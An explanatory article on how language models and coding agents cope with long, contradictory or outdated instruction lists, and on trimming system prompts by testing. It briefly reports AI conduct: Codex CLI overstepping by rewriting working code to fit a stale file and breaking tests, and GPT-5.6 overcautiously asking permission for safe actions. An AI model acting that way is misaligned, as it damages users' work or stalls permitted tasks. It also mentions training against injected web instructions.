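Word bans lost the least, so the ban on "it is important to note" is probably less affected than other kinds of rules. According to Vasileva, this is because the model has to keep track throughout the text to meet a sentence count, but not to leave out a word.

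With eight rules, the models kept any given rule 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, kept every rule in fewer than half of its outputs once there were seven, and twelve of the fifteen models reached that point at three rules or fewer. (Some low scores may have another cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its answer with the required tags only 47% of the time, and the program then scored the whole response.)

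Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent for most pairs of rules. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature, such as two rules that both fail when the number of sentences is wrong. But multiplying the average rate gives $0.41^8$, or about 0.08%, far below the measured 5.7%. This estimate is too low because the average mixes strong and weak models. If half of the models kept each rule 80% of the time and the other half 2%, the average would also be 41%, but 8.4% of outputs would keep all eight rules. To use the formula, a developer needs rates for their own model and rules.

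Telling a model to plan before writing didn't help. A second pass to check and revise let GPT-5.5 handle one more rule before falling below half, but didn't improve Claude Opus 4.7's results.

### Reports with hundreds of required words

IFScale, a benchmark from Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, uses many more rules but much simpler ones. A model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, and a program counts how many appear. The lists run from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10. Twenty models wrote five reports at each length, and their scores fell in three ways:

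| Decline | Examples | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | Almost perfect up to 150 words or more, then a steeper fall |
| Linear | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A steady loss as the list grows |
| Exponential | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout | An early collapse, levelling off at 7–15% |

When given a list of 500 words to include, the best model included 68% of them. Models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list, mostly when it had 150 to 200 words. On very long lists, they missed words almost equally often throughout, so putting the important rules first would help less.

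Part of the loss with 500 words on the list may have come from short reports. OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from it.

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications. Three of the original models produced much the same curves as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on lists of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750. These curves are rough because the experiment made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total.

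GPT-5.5 therefore seems able to follow 5,000 rules in one test and fewer than seven in the other. The scoring explains part of the difference. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50 of them, which Vasileva would count as a failure. The kind of rule also matters, since a required word only has to appear once, anywhere in the report, while every new sentence changes the sentence count.

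Arize concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but acknowledges that a model's ability to include words is only a proxy for its ability to follow other instructions. The results are good evidence that a current model can cover a long list of points, but much weaker evidence that it can obey a long list of rules about form.

### Rules that contradict each other

A long prompt often has several authors who may not have read one another's rules. Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and found "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" in a single request. The system prompt, the skill files and the user had each contributed instructions. Anthropic says that Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think harder. OpenAI warns that when instructions conflict, a higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking and worse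 output. Neither company reports how often these problems occur.

Vasileva also tested pairs of rules that no text can satisfy together. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers with a given sum, the models kept the ban 91% of the time and never produced the sum. When one rule banned the letter "e" and another required a word containing it, they kept the requirement 73% of the time and never kept the ban. If a prompt contains a contradiction, the model may therefore break the same rule nearly every time, and that rule may be the more important one.

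*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* found that a contradictory rule had no effect on how often Claude Code followed the original one. The agent had to start every function with a tracking comment, and in some sessions a second file banned comments inside functions. It added the tracking comment to 64.1% of functions when the ban was present and 63.7% when it wasn't. The experiment measured compliance only with the tracking rule. In sessions with the ban, every function that followed that rule broke the ban.

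Repeating a rule can cause problems even when no rules conflict. According to OpenAI, repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe actions that the user already expects.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

A rule can also conflict with the project it describes. A team may tell its coding agent to report progress with Python's print function, later move all its code to the logging library, and forget to update the instruction. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed since they were added.

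Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for an outdated convention and the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those runs broke the project's original tests.

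The fix was one sentence in the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote existing code. The test had no neutral sentence as a control, but extra text alone is very unlikely to cause an 87-point rise.

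Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Models are trained to give tool output lower priority, which protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The explanation fits the results, but a direct test would be to deliver the same file as tool output and check whether the agent still follows it.

In all 40 projects, the file was out of date and the code was right. But a team that wants to move from print to logging may write the new rule before changing the code. With the added sentence, its agents would probably keep using print. The sentence suits projects with settled conventions, while a team in the middle of a change would do better to correct the file than to add it.

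### The size and layout of an instruction file

Developers often try to make agents follow instructions more reliably by shortening or rearranging their instruction files. The study with the tracking comment tested this in 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It varied the file's length, the rule's position, the number of files and whether they included a contradictory rule.

| What changed | Compliance with the tracking rule |
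|---|---|
| 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Rule at the top, a quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| One file, two files, or two plus files in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence against an effect is stronger for length than for position or the number of files, where the study could rule out only effects larger than about 6 points. The task mattered much more. Compliance ranged from 45% when the agent reorganised a sidebar to 84% when it built a button.

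The result for length doesn't contradict Vasileva's. The extra lines were background and conventions like those in real projects, and the study measured only whether the agent followed one simple rule. It suggests that a longer file won't necessarily weaken a given rule, but it can't show whether the agent followed everything else in the file.

During these sessions, the odds that the agent complied fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 75% compliance, or odds of 3 to 1, would have odds of $3 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 1.7$ to 1 after ten more functions, or 63% compliance. This average is exploratory, and the tasks differed greatly, with a steep fall in one and no overall trend in another. The first omission typically came at the fourth function, so forgetting late in a long session can't explain all the omissions.

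### What the Claude Code deletion shows

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt contained strong rules to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. Anthropic knew some of the rules were wrong for some users but kept them because older models did worse without them.

An unchanged score doesn't show that each removed rule was useless, since some may have helped while others did harm. Anthropic also moved some of the guidance elsewhere. Its instructions on verification and code review are now in skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and its instructions for tools are in the tool descriptions.

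A coding evaluation may also fail to measure what a rule was meant to change. A test that checks only whether code runs can't detect a change in the code's comments or in the tone an agent takes with its user. In Harada's coding tasks, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as the researchers added style rules, but the share that also obeyed every style rule fell sharply.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a harmful action never occurs in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean runs, a model could still be deleting a file in about one of every 333 sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluations or say whether it tested for such harms separately.

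OpenAI's advice is similar. In its tests of GPT-5.6, the leaner system prompts that raised scores also cut token use by 41–66%. Its GPT-5.5 guide says that older prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed more help, and that this can make answers mechanical. Yet its GPT-6.2 guide offers sample prompts with many rules, including four on coding style. It presents them as remedies for behaviour seen in those models, and suggests trying them if a developer sees the same behaviour. The presence of that behaviour seems a better test of whether a rule belongs in a prompt than the prompt's length.

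### Pruning the memo prompt

OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. The writer of the memo prompt should first read it for duplicates, contradictions and outdated lines, which need no experiment. Each remaining element then needs an outcome to measure:

| Element | What to compare with and without it |
|---|---|
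| "Frank" | Justified and unjustified criticisms, on good and poor memos |
| Ban on "it is important to note" | Reviews that contain the phrase or a close relative |
| "Do not invent figures" | Reviews with a figure that the memo doesn't support |
| "Check your draft…" | Unsupported figures, other errors, tokens used |

Where possible, a program should check whether outputs follow the rules. Harada and colleagues gave models five rules at once and measured how many outputs followed all five. The figure was 57% when a program checked the outputs and 82% when GPT-4o judged them.

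Removing one sentence at a time can give the wrong answer when two sentences guard against the same fault. Suppose that the share of reviews with an invented figure were as follows:

| | With the self-check | Without the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| With "Do not invent figures" | 10% | 11% |
| Without "Do not invent figures" | 11% | 25% |

Removing either sentence alone seems to make almost no difference, because the other still limits invention. A writer who deleted both on that evidence would more than double the rate of invention. It is better to try removing both together first. If nothing gets worse, both can go, and if invention rises, the writer can try each one alone and keep the shorter one that works.

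The writer also has to decide in advance how much worse the reviews may get, since a small test will seldom find any difference. If 10% of reviews contain an invented figure and the writer would accept anything below 15%, the number of independent reviews needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.05^2} \approx 445$$

1.645 replaces 1.96 because only an increase matters here. With this many reviews, a harmless deletion has an 80% chance of passing.

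The phrase ban is easier to test. If the phrase appears in none of 300 independent reviews written without the ban, its true rate is probably below 1%, and the ban can be removed. Rana's results give another reason to remove it, since naming a very unlikely word can make that word more common.

After several deletions, the writer should compare the short prompt with the original on new memos, because small losses can add up and some deletions may have passed by luck. If the reviewing agent can send email, the writer should keep the rule against sending the review to anyone else without testing its deletion, because a few hundred runs can't show that such a rule is unnecessary.

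The deleted sentences are worth keeping in a separate file, along with the model's name and the test results. When the writer changes models, they can use the same memos to check whether an old fault has returned and which remaining rules the new model no longer needs.
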